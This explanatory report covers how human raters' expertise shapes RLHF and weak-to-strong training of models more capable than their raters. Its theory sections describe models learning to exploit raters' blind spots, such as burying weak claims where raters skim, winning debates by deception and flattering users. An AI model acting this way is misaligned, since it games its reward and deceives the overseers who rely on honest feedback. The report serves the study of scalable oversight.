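# How the expertise of human raters affects the training of models more capable than they are

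## The question, and the concepts needed to follow it

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgements. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In a typical case, a person with no medical training compares two answers to a question about whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Both answers come from a model with far more medical knowledge than the person. One is a short, confident statement that there is no problem. The other includes a point about kidney function and a recommendation to ask a pharmacist. The person picks one, perhaps the wrong one, and goes on to the next pair.

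*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes training on human feedback as very effective where people can tell good behaviour from bad. Problems arise where they can't. This report asks how far ahead of its raters a model can be before their feedback stops improving it, and how much further ahead it could be if the raters were experts. A rater is a person who gives feedback on a model's outputs. Raters are experts if they could do the task well unaided, and amateurs otherwise. The label depends on the task, so a pharmacist is an amateur when rating tax advice.

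When a program can check a model's answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests, developers can reward correct answers without a rater's opinion. Health advice, long explanations and most writing have no such check.

### From one choice to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions, because a raw language model only continues the text it receives. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

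*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case of training that used relatively little direct human judgement. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model. The reinforcement learning step then used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model provided every score in that step by predicting what a contractor would have preferred.

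A rater's mistake enters at the ranking and travels through that guess. The usual reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices by a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose that amateurs comparing two health answers of equal medical quality choose the more confident one 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices will score the confident answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It will add roughly the same bonus to confident answers about other illnesses, even though no rater saw those answers, so the main model can raise its score by dropping a caveat. With enough training against a flawed score like this, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert gives several real biases that can pass from raters to the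 final model, including preferences for long answers and for answers that flatter the user's beliefs.

More opinions from the same kind of rater will not expose such a fault. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by asking contractors which outputs they preferred. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it cannot reveal errors that both groups share. To find those errors, an experimenter needs a gold judgement, which is the best available verdict on true quality and is used only to score the result, not in training.

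### Four aspects of feedback quality

Accuracy is how often a rater's verdict matches the gold judgement. Consistency is how often raters match each other, or themselves on another day. Consistency is much easier to measure, so people readily mistake it for accuracy, but raters can agree and still be wrong. *BayesJudge* (2026) studies three experts and five crowdworkers who compared pairs of machine-written summaries, and estimates how each rater's verdicts differ from the likely true ones. The experts disagreed with one another in a structured way, while the crowdworkers agreed by falling back on calling the pair a tie. Selecting raters by agreement would therefore have favoured the crowdworkers. The pool is small, and the method infers the true verdicts instead of observing them, so the result illustrates the problem more than it measures its size.

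The direction of raters' errors matters as much as their number. If two raters each judge 100 pairs of answers and get 80 right, one might make 20 random errors through lapses of attention, while the other makes 20 systematic errors, all on pairs where the worse answer sounds more confident. A majority vote of five independent raters of the first kind is right about 94% of the time, but a majority vote of five hundred raters of the second kind is still right only 80% of the time. A developer can therefore reduce random error, but not systematic error, by paying for more ratings. Lack of expertise is an obvious source of systematic error, since people who don't know a subject tend to be misled by the same things.

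The last aspect is how much information each judgement contains. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 7 carries at most 2.8. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes rubrics in which experts write 10 to 40 separate criteria for each prompt, so that training can reward the parts of an answer that succeeded and penalise the rest. A written critique can also give the reason for a verdict. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, develop training methods around critiques for subjects where experts can still judge well but have time to review only a few outputs.

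Detailed feedback is worth little if the critic lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an "expert" model wrote critiques of the actions of three smaller models, which then trained on the critiques. The experiment separately varied how precisely the critic was told what counts as a mistake and whether it could see privileged information such as the reference solution. Removing the privileged information lowered the trained models' success by 7.5% on average, while a minimal instruction kept most of the benefit as long as the critic had that information. The experiment varied the quality of feedback but not the capability gap between the critic and the models it trained. The critic was also given information such as the reference solution, so it is only a rough stand-in for a human specialist, who has to work the answer out.

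### Why a less able supervisor can still help

Training feedback often no longer comes from one person working alone, so this report uses "supervisor" for whatever supplies it. A supervisor may be a rater, a group of raters, a model, or a person working with a model's help.

Judging an answer often takes less skill than producing it, so a model may still learn a lot from a supervisor it has surpassed. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 with pencil and paper takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. Comparing two answers takes even less skill, since the rater doesn't need to know what a perfect answer would contain.

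The advantage is uneven, though. The amateur in the medical case can notice that an answer contradicts itself or ignores an allergy mentioned in the question, but not that a dose is ten times too high. For some outputs the advantage may disappear. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, or even whether it does what the user asked.

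Their second reason for hope is that a model that can write complicated code has probably already learned, from its initial training on text, much of what separates good code from bad. The supervisor's feedback then only has to steer the model towards the right one of the things it can already do, rather than teach it a new skill, and flawed feedback might be enough for that. But flawed feedback might also teach the model to reproduce the flaws, because the training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels.

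### Supervisor gap, tolerable gap and performance gap recovered

The supervisor gap is the difference between a model's ability to do a given task and its supervisor's. If the model alone answers 85% of a set of medical questions correctly and the rater alone answers 40%, the gap is 45 percentage points. Feedback quality is how well the rater can judge someone else's attempt at the task. An experimenter can change either the rater's ability or the feedback quality while holding the other fixed. For example, a rater who gets twice as long to read each answer may give better feedback without gaining any medical knowledge.

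The gap between raters and models also changes as either improves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that human raters will have to improve as AI does if their feedback is to stay useful. In one of its experiments, the raters improved enough that an AI assistant no longer helped them.

Researchers have no settled term for the limit on how large the supervisor gap can be, so this report uses "tolerable gap" to mean the largest supervisor gap at which training on the supervisor's feedback still meets a stated standard of true quality. The tolerable gap therefore depends on the standard chosen. A low standard is that the model is better than it was before training, and a much higher one is that it is nearly as good as expert feedback would have made it. The same model with the same raters can meet the first standard and fail the second.

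The nearest thing in common use is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. They needed it for weak-to-strong experiments, in which a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. Such an experiment takes three measurements against known correct answers: the score of the weak supervisor, the score of the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels, and a ceiling, which is the score of the same strong model after training on the correct answers. Then

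PGR = (trained model − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the trained model scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the trained model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Burns and colleagues found that PGR varied greatly between tasks. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same formula.

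PGR can hide the effect of a better supervisor. If a supervisor scoring 70 replaces the one scoring 60, and the trained model's score rises from 72 to 76, PGR is now 6/10, which is still 0.6, even though the trained model is better. PGR also doesn't account for the model's performance before training. If careful prompting could already get a score of 74 from the model, training that left it at 72 did harm, but PGR would still be 0.6. PGR alone therefore doesn't show whether the feedback improved the model, or whether an expert's feedback would have improved it more.

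### Cotra's proposal of 2021

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, framed the problem in a way that much later work has followed. She started with health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, seemed to her to contain enough information about illness to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But by default it only continued text in the manner of a random internet user. The problem was how people who understood less about illness than the model could get its best advice out of it, and how they would know that they had.

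She called such models narrowly superhuman, meaning that they could outdo a particular group of people at a particular task. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which have no exact training signal. She set aside tasks like the board game Go, where winning and losing supply a signal that can take a program past every human player. The closest existing success she could point to was a 2020 OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. Its model came to write better summaries than the posters had, but the paid raters could still evaluate nearly all of them.

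To go further she proposed what came to be known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. She gave three examples:

- Expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who can't code, or couldn't solve the puzzles, then try to train it to the same standard.
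- Specialists in a field such as economics or physics train a model to give long-form answers to questions in that field, and people who know very little about the field try to match the result.
- People fluent in both English and French train a model to translate. The people who try to match them are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary.

She expected the help to come from some mixture of models that explain or look things up, ways of splitting a hard question among many people, and better training for the raters. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) expanded the idea into a fuller protocol. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they may not use any help from the experts, including existing written material. They stop when they are convinced that the model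 performs well. The experts get involved only after that, when they compare the model with one trained under their own careful supervision. In the medical version, non-clinicians would have to get sound advice from a model without consulting a clinician or a medical text. Critics doubted from the start that any general method could pass such a test, because people reward what looks good to them.

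In a sandwiching experiment, the choice of people and model fixes the size of the supervisor gap, and researchers try to raise feedback quality until the gap stops mattering. Each experiment therefore gives one point on the curve that would show how large a gap is tolerable. Cotra wanted researchers to go beyond one point by showing, or at least arguing, that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger.

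The design also depends on having people who are better than the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* raises the same difficulty for measurement, since researchers may need new ways to obtain gold judgements once an AI's ratings are indistinguishable in quality from an expert's. For that stage, Cotra suggested an experiment with stock-picking. Professional analysts and ordinary people would both rate a model's picks, with the best available assistance, and researchers would check whether models trained on the two sets of ratings behave alike. Alternatively, researchers could wait a year and compare those models with one trained on how prices actually moved.

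## Theory: which rater errors a more capable model corrects and which it learns

Some of the raters' mistakes cancel out over many ratings, while others end up in the model's behaviour. The mathematical work is mostly about telling the two kinds of mistake apart.

### Random error makes feedback expensive

Suppose that a rater compares two answers and, with probability e, picks the worse one purely by chance. Suppose also that a rater who never slipped would prefer answers with a certain feature, such as a mention of kidney function, in a share p of all pairs. The real rater will prefer them in this share:

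observed share = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

The feature's advantage over a coin flip is multiplied by (1 − 2e), so it shrinks but keeps its direction. Chance variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect. The number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Rater accuracy | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Labels needed, relative to a perfect rater |
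|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

Raters who are right 60% of the time therefore need nine times as many labels as raters who are right 80% of the time. Suppose the kidney feature actually marks the better answer in 60% of pairs. Perfect raters would need about 100 comparisons to show a preference for it two standard errors above an even split. Raters who are 80% accurate would need about 270, and raters who are 60% accurate about 2,500.

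Less accurate raters require even more labels if the developer tries to settle each pair before moving on to the next. Matching one rater who is 80% accurate takes a majority vote of 17 independent raters who are each 60% accurate. So if errors are random and new pairs are cheap, it is better to get one opinion on each of many pairs than many opinions on a few.

If this were the only difference between experts and amateurs, developers could choose between them on price. An expert who is right 80% of the time would be worth up to nine times the rate of an amateur who is right 60% of the time, because nine times as many amateur labels would produce the same model. The supervisor gap would matter because better answers differ in subtler ways, which pushes an amateur's accuracy towards 50%. At 51%, the amateur would need 900 times as many labels as the expert. Buying that many would be ruinously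 expensive, but it would still work at any accuracy above 50%.

### Systematic error survives any number of raters

The calculation above assumes that raters are right more often than wrong on every kind of output. On some kinds, each amateur might be right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident. The majority vote of 11 independent amateurs would then be right about 25% of the time, and that of 101 about 2% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time.

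Overall accuracy figures can hide this. Suppose that amateurs are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the outputs and 40% of the time on the remaining tenth. One amateur is then right 76% of the time overall, and a majority of 101 is right about 90% of the time. But on the difficult tenth, the majority is almost always wrong, while one amateur is still right 40% of the time. Real amateurs are not fully independent, since they read the same websites and fall for the same tricks, so voting corrects fewer errors than this example suggests and also adds fewer.

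A reward model fits the raters' average choice. If 60% of raters prefer the worse answer, more labels only make the reward model more likely to score that answer higher.

### Training seeks out the raters' blind spots

A fault that affects a tenth of outputs can affect a larger share as training proceeds. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because raters overrate them.

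The effect is easiest to see in a system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that raters mistake for a strength, and these flawed answers get the top scores. A random answer has a 1% chance of being flawed, but the system will pick a flawed answer 63% of the time when it chooses from 100, and more than 99% of the time when it chooses from 500. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model instead of choosing among finished answers, but it also makes the flaw more common. A small sample of outputs from before training can therefore make raters look much more reliable than they will be by the end of training.

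*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. It argues that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that the agents will probably make errors unlike human ones, so a reviewer's experience with colleagues' mistakes may be of limited use. The paper offers no measurements for either claim, but the second is a reason to doubt that ordinary professional expertise will transfer fully to reviewing a model's work.

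*Informed oversight*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a more precise version. An overseer estimates how good each of an agent's actions is and rewards the agent accordingly. From the agent's perspective, maximising that reward amounts to maximising true quality if the estimate is "efficient" relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict which way the estimate is wrong.

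Under this condition, whether an error is random or systematic depends on the model as well as the rater. Suppose raters read the first three paragraphs of an answer carefully and skim the rest. A weak model cannot exploit this, and the raters' mistakes look like noise scattered over its outputs. A more capable model could learn from the scores alone to put its weakest claims in the fourth paragraph, which would make the errors systematic even though the raters are as careful as before.

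A more capable model can also produce flawed outputs that a weaker one could not, such as a long derivation with one well-hidden false step, but it can produce better honest answers too. Which of these training favors depends on whether the raters would score the best honest answer above the most convincing bad one. There is often little reason to expect this of amateur raters on a technical subject.

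### How a student can do better than its supervisor

Besides searching for high scores, as discussed so far, the model has knowledge of its own, which can protect it from its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels often outperformed the weaker model. Theorists have since tried to explain how the stronger model, which they call the "student", can improve on the labels it is trained to match.

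Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave one of the clearest answers. In their setting, the supervisor and the student each give every input a number, such as a quality score. The error of either one is the average squared difference between its numbers and the correct ones. The student trains on the supervisor's numbers and gets as close to them as it can. Whatever difference remains between the trained student and its supervisor, again squared and averaged, is the misfit. Their main theorem is short:

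student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the trained student still differs from the supervisor by 2, the student's error is at most 3, so the remaining differences, on balance, correct the supervisor's errors.

The proof represents each possible way of scoring the inputs as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The scoring rules available to the student form a region. Charikar and colleagues assume that this region is convex, meaning that any blend of two rules in the region is also in the region, and that the correct rule lies inside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the correct rule form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality,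 with the distance from the supervisor to the correct rule as the longest side of the triangle.

Suppose a rater gives higher scores late in the day. The model's input includes the question and the answer but not the time of day, so the model cannot learn this habit, and training filters it out. If the rater gives higher scores to confident answers, the model can learn that habit in full, because the answer's text shows how confident it is.

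Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version of the inequality for a student that can only approximate the correct rule and trains on a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. They assume nothing about how the supervisor arrives at its labels. The convexity condition holds when a developer trains only a model's last linear layer.

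However, a very capable student may be flexible enough to reproduce every label. Its misfit is then zero, and the theorem guarantees only that it will be no worse than its supervisor. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only when the student cannot represent some of the supervisor's errors. Large language models are trained on a lot of text by people who hold common misconceptions, and they can probably represent "what a layperson would find convincing" easily. If so, an amateur's characteristic errors are among those a language model is least likely to filter out.

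### Supervisors with equal accuracy can have different value

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turned this observation into an exact result. They split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits the representable part in full and filters out the rest. It also has a floor, which is the error it would have even after training on perfect labels, because it may be unable to represent the correct rule exactly. For a student that settles on the closest rule it can represent:

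student's error = floor + representable part of the supervisor's error

Their simplest example has a floor of 2 and two directions, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. The supervisors' errors have an average size of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, so their average total error is 5 regardless of which direction has the larger error. If the 4 is in the direction that the student can't represent, the student inherits only the 1 and ends with an error of 3. If the 4 is in the representable direction, the student ends with an error of 6, worse than its supervisors. The two cases differ only in the kind of mistake the supervisors make, since the student, the floor and the supervisors' accuracy are the same in both.

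A more accurate supervisor can therefore be a worse teacher. If the floor is still 2 and an expert has an error of only 3, all of it in the representable direction, the expert's student ends with an error of 5. If an amateur has an error of 5, with 4 of it in the direction that the student filters out, the amateur's student ends with an error of 3. The theory doesn't show that real experts and amateurs differ in this way, but it does mean that comparing their accuracy isn't enough to decide which of them should supply the training feedback.

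Li and Cai show that a developer cannot, in general, tell from raters' disagreements which rater to trust. They construct two worlds in which each of two supervisors labels every input the same way, and only the correct answers differ between the worlds. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. No amount of unlabelled data or comparison between the supervisors can reveal which world the developer is in.

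A modest number of correct labels can show which mix of supervisors to use. The expected loss from choosing the wrong mix falls in proportion to the number of correct labels, and at worst the number required grows with the number of supervisors available, whatever the size of the student. For human feedback, this suggests that experts could label a small sample, which the developer could use to decide how much weight to give each group of amateurs. However, correct labels on common questions may reveal little about rare ones, and Li and Cai find that the number of correct labels needed can rise steeply when the important cases are rare.

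These results leave out several things that matter for training a language model:

- The student is linear, so adding two sets of labels together simply adds their effects. That covers a frozen model with a new final layer. In ordinary fine-tuning the model's internal features change as well, so the boundary between errors that it can and can't represent may move during training.
- Squared loss suits numerical scores, whereas raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the link between misfit and gain to classification, which is much closer to choosing. Li and Cai's results on comparing supervisors have no such extension yet.
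- The inputs are fixed. The theorems bound a student's average error over a given set of cases, but in RLHF the main model goes looking for the cases with the highest scores. A reward model could have a small average error and still be badly wrong about exactly the answers that training finds.

The last omission seems the most serious. Filtering might make a reward model better than its raters on average, but training would still reward the main model for finding the remaining errors. Li and Cai's experiments are also all synthetic. In one constructed group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors were strongly structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same pattern.

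### More weak labels can remove the gain

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe conditions under which more labels don't always help, contrary to what the calculation for random error implies. A teacher learns a linear rule from a limited set of noisy examples, then labels new inputs for a student. The two have the same capacity and training method, so neither is more capable in the usual sense. The student can still beat its teacher, but in general only when the number of labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the signal, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's rule, including the noise the teacher learned from its own training data.

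In the earlier calculation, the errors averaged out because each label's error was independent of the others. Here, the teacher made its mistakes during its own training and repeats them in every label it supplies. The same problem arises with a single rater who has fixed misconceptions, or with a large pool of raters who all learned the subject from the same source. Recruiting people with different backgrounds might therefore help more than collecting further labels from the same people.

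Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the student more features than its teacher, which creates a supervisor gap. In one regime, the student still improves on the teacher only when the number of labels is within a bounded range. In another, it improves only if it is larger than a certain threshold, and extra labels then help. The scarcer resource, labels or features, determines how much of the teacher's error passes to the student. These students train without any penalty until they match their labels exactly. Developers usually stop earlier or penalize the model for drifting too far, so the exact ranges probably don't apply to their models.

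The length of training can matter as much as the number of labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a strong student model that, unlike Li and Cai's, learns new features as it trains. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. The weak teacher can use the easy signals, but it does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student could in principle label every input correctly.

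The strong model learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. The weak model labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, and the strong model learns to associate the hard signal with the same labels. It can then handle inputs that contain only the hard signal, which the weak model labels at random. With plenty of data, the strong model makes almost no errors on new cases, even though its answers still differ from many of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the model matched every label, its error rose almost to the weak model's level.

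This is probably the most encouraging mechanism for amateur raters. An amateur might reject an answer because it contradicts itself, without noticing that it also gives a dangerous dose. The model being trained can then learn to avoid the dose too, but only if the two faults occur together often enough. It also helps that the weak model, which corresponds to the amateur, only guesses on the hard inputs. If amateurs preferred the dangerous dose whenever it appeared alone, the model being trained would learn the opposite from those cases.

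Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, are less optimistic about labels that are biased throughout. They treat a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, and training as a change in the weight each one gets. The supervisor's labels show roughly which way of answering the developer wants, but with a bias. A student trained directly on these labels learns the bias too, which leaves an error that more data doesn't remove.

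They also analyse label refinement, in which the strong model sees examples of the weak labels and then writes improved labels for itself to train on. The strong model may recognise what the supervisor was trying to say, but an error remains here too, because it cannot tell from biased examples exactly which way of answering the developer intends and so keeps giving some weight to the wrong ones.

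Somerstep and colleagues found an idealised statistical procedure that combines the same weak labels with information already in the strong model and converges on the right answer. It may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Still, it is evidence that better methods, as well as better raters, could remove a systematic error if the form of the bias is known well enough. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for amateurs' errors on hard questions.

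### Whether the overseer must be more capable than the agent

Well before these theorems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued that an overseer should be more capable than the agent it trains. An agent that maximises its overseer's approval has an incentive to exploit any flaw in the overseer's judgement, and an overseer who understands less than the agent will miss some flaws. For safety, the overseer can approve only actions whose benefits it understands, but then the agent has no reason to use knowledge the overseer lacks. In this report's terms, Christiano wanted a supervisor gap of zero or less.

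Such an overseer is hard to find for a very capable model. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* proposes building one in stages. An agent that takes much longer over each judgement may be able to supervise one slightly more capable than itself. The new agent can then supervise a slightly smarter one, and so on, until the result is limited by technology rather than by the overseer's ability. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed a related training method for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate as a whole. It builds up the training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. A person might start out more capable than the model and later use it as an assistant, so that the two together remain more capable than the next version.

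If every stage worked, the first human's expertise would matter mainly for starting the process. Each stage would need to cross only a small gap in capability, and these gaps could add up to a very large one. But because each new agent learns from the judgement of the last, the process doesn't guarantee that a later stage will remove a systematic error made by the first overseer.

*Informed oversight* warns that an overseer can struggle to give the right rewards even to an agent less capable than itself. For example, an art expert who has never seen the original might be unable to tell that a painting is a copy, even though the agent knows where the picture came from. The overseer needs to know the relevant things that the agent knows, and general ability only partly substitutes for that knowledge.

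The weak-to-strong theorems prove that a student can outperform a less capable supervisor. This mostly doesn't contradict Christiano, because the theorems concern the average error of a student that matches labels on a fixed set of cases, whereas he was concerned with an agent that searches for whatever its overseer will approve. A developer could reasonably accept a large capability gap between supervisor and model when training a model to match labels, but only a much smaller gap when training an agent that searches for approval.

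In debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a human judge who may know less than either. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that this method may need judges above some threshold of skill.

A threshold could arise at the point where the judge sides with the honest debater in half of debates when both sides argue as well as they can. If the judge does so in 55% of debates, honesty wins more often and training will reinforce it. If the figure is 45%, deception wins more often and training will produce better and better deceivers. A judge who reached 80% would speed up training compared with one at 55% but wouldn't change its direction. If debate does work this way, the value of expertise depends heavily on whether it raises a judge above 50%, and replacing a good judge with an excellent one may add much less.

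### What the theory predicts about expertise

The same 50% dividing line appears in the vote of 101 amateurs and in the debate. Above it, a supervisor's weakness makes training more expensive, but below it, more feedback makes the result worse. This suggests that, for training that pursues high scores, the gap between raters and model stops being tolerable roughly when the model can produce, and training can find, a kind of output for which most raters prefer the worse answer. Theory doesn't give a number for that point, which will depend on the subject and on how hard the developer trains.

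The theory also leaves open whether a more capable model is safer or more dangerous with the same raters. Better knowledge helps a model correct for its supervisor's mistakes, as with the hard signals, but it also helps the model predict and exploit them. Determining which effect is stronger will take experiments, and most of the theory varies only the kind of error or only the student. Li and Cai change the kind of error in the feedback but keep the same student. Zeinalpour and Najafi vary the student's size and the number of labels, but not whether the teacher's errors resemble a human amateur's.

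The clearest prediction is that experts widen the tolerable gap mainly by removing systematic errors that the model would otherwise learn. The amateurs, for example, are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of outputs and 40% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 76%. One group of experts improves to 90% on the ordinary outputs but stays at 40% on the difficult ones, for an overall accuracy of 85%. Another stays at 80% on the ordinary outputs but reaches 60% on the difficult ones, for an overall accuracy of 78%. The 85% group looks far better and would cut the number of labels needed on ordinary outputs by almost half, but a model trained on its feedback would still learn the raters' errors on the difficult tenth. Many developers would hardly think the 78% group worth the extra pay, but a model trained on its feedback would learn to judge the difficult outputs correctly.

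## Comparisons of expert and amateur ratings of the same outputs

According to the theory, systematic error does more harm than random error, but only observation can show which kind real amateurs make. Researchers can study this by showing the same material to people with different expertise and comparing their verdicts, without training a model. Most of these studies vary the rater and keep the outputs fixed, so they measure feedback quality but don't directly measure how large a supervisor gap is tolerable.

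### What amateurs can work out with a search engine

GPQA is a 2023 test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39%, and later models have done substantially better.

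By 2023, a model had done slightly better than skilled amateurs on questions that specialists could mostly answer. Web access had done little to close the gap between the amateurs and the specialists.

These scores probably understate how well the same people could rate a model's answers, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. We can roughly convert the scores by assuming that people either know the answer or guess at random. Non-experts, who scored 34%, would then know the answer to 12% of questions, and experts, who scored 65%, would know 53%. If they instead compared the right answer with one wrong answer, the non-experts would choose correctly 56% of the time and the experts 77%. By the formula for random error, about 20 non-expert labels would replace one expert label.

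The real ratio could be much better or much worse. A model's answer usually comes with an explanation, which may help a rater check it or make a wrong answer more convincing. GPQA's accuracy figures also don't show whether the non-experts' mistakes were spread across the three wrong options or concentrated on a tempting one. If they were concentrated, extra labels would not help.

The best-known part of the test is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. Selecting questions this way guarantees a wide gap between the two groups, so human scores on Diamond exaggerate the value of expertise, even for graduate-level science.

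### Disagreement that random error could explain

Few collections of ratings allow a comparison of experts and amateurs on the same outputs. In PRISM, for example, only one participant rates each conversation. MultiPref is an exception. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each rated twice by people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and twice by ordinary crowdworkers.

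*Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref to compare expert and crowdworker ratings. It includes only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, which avoids the need for an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. The experts disagreed with the crowdworkers on 23.6% of these pairs.

Random error alone could produce that result, without any effect of expertise. If every rater, expert or not, independently picked the better answer 72% of the time, the two groups would still differ on about 23% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Other results also suggest a lot of noise. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, after leaving out those where all the raters had at most a slight preference.

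*Whose Gold?* also applies its method to MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers. Both the test's creators and recruited experts had rated the answers, and the two groups differed on 30.5% of 246 items, more than the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref did. Two groups can therefore differ this much without an obvious difference in expertise. The comparison doesn't show that crowdworkers are as good as experts, because the two datasets used different tasks and models.

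Despite this disagreement, the six models in MultiPref ranked the same with either group's labels. Crowdworkers may therefore be good enough for deciding which of a few models is best. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, and changing the group of raters would change many of their labels.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller comparison, with answers from a model built by the Chinese company Baichuan. One group of raters were highly educated internal annotators who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, and the other were people hired from the general public. Both groups rated 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and said whether the first answer was better, the same or worse.

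The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or nine or ten pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference where the other saw none. The public therefore rarely preferred an answer that the internal raters thought worse, which suggests that they missed differences more than they systematically preferred bad answers. However, the paper's main text calls the internal raters domain experts, while its appendix describes training in annotation, which is not the same as knowing the subject. The model was also fairly small, with 13 billion parameters, so amateurs may have been able to spot many of its mistakes.

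Yan and colleagues also compared both groups with an AI grader that mainly used GPT-4. It agreed with the trained group on 64% of items and with the public on 44%. The main text puts the 64% next to the 70% agreement between the human groups, as if AI feedback had turned out slightly less reliable than human feedback. The two figures are not comparable. Staff picked the 85 items for the AI test and deliberately concentrated on cases where the human groups had disagreed. (They can't have used only disagreements from the 209 pairs, since there were only about 63.)

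When two groups disagree about an item, GPT-4's grade can match at most one of them. Selecting items on which the trained group and the public disagreed therefore lowered GPT-4's agreement with both, and an ordinary sample would probably have given higher figures. The test suggests that GPT-4 agreed with the trained group more often than with the public on these items. The trained group may have been more accurate, or it may have shared some of GPT-4's preferences.

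Amateurs can also match experts. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015), crowdworkers read 60 sentences from a biomedical collection and chose which of four types of relationship each expressed. Three experts had already labelled the same sentences. On the 20 where all three agreed, the crowdworkers' most common answer always matched theirs. The study predates today's language models, but its task resembles much of the later rating work.

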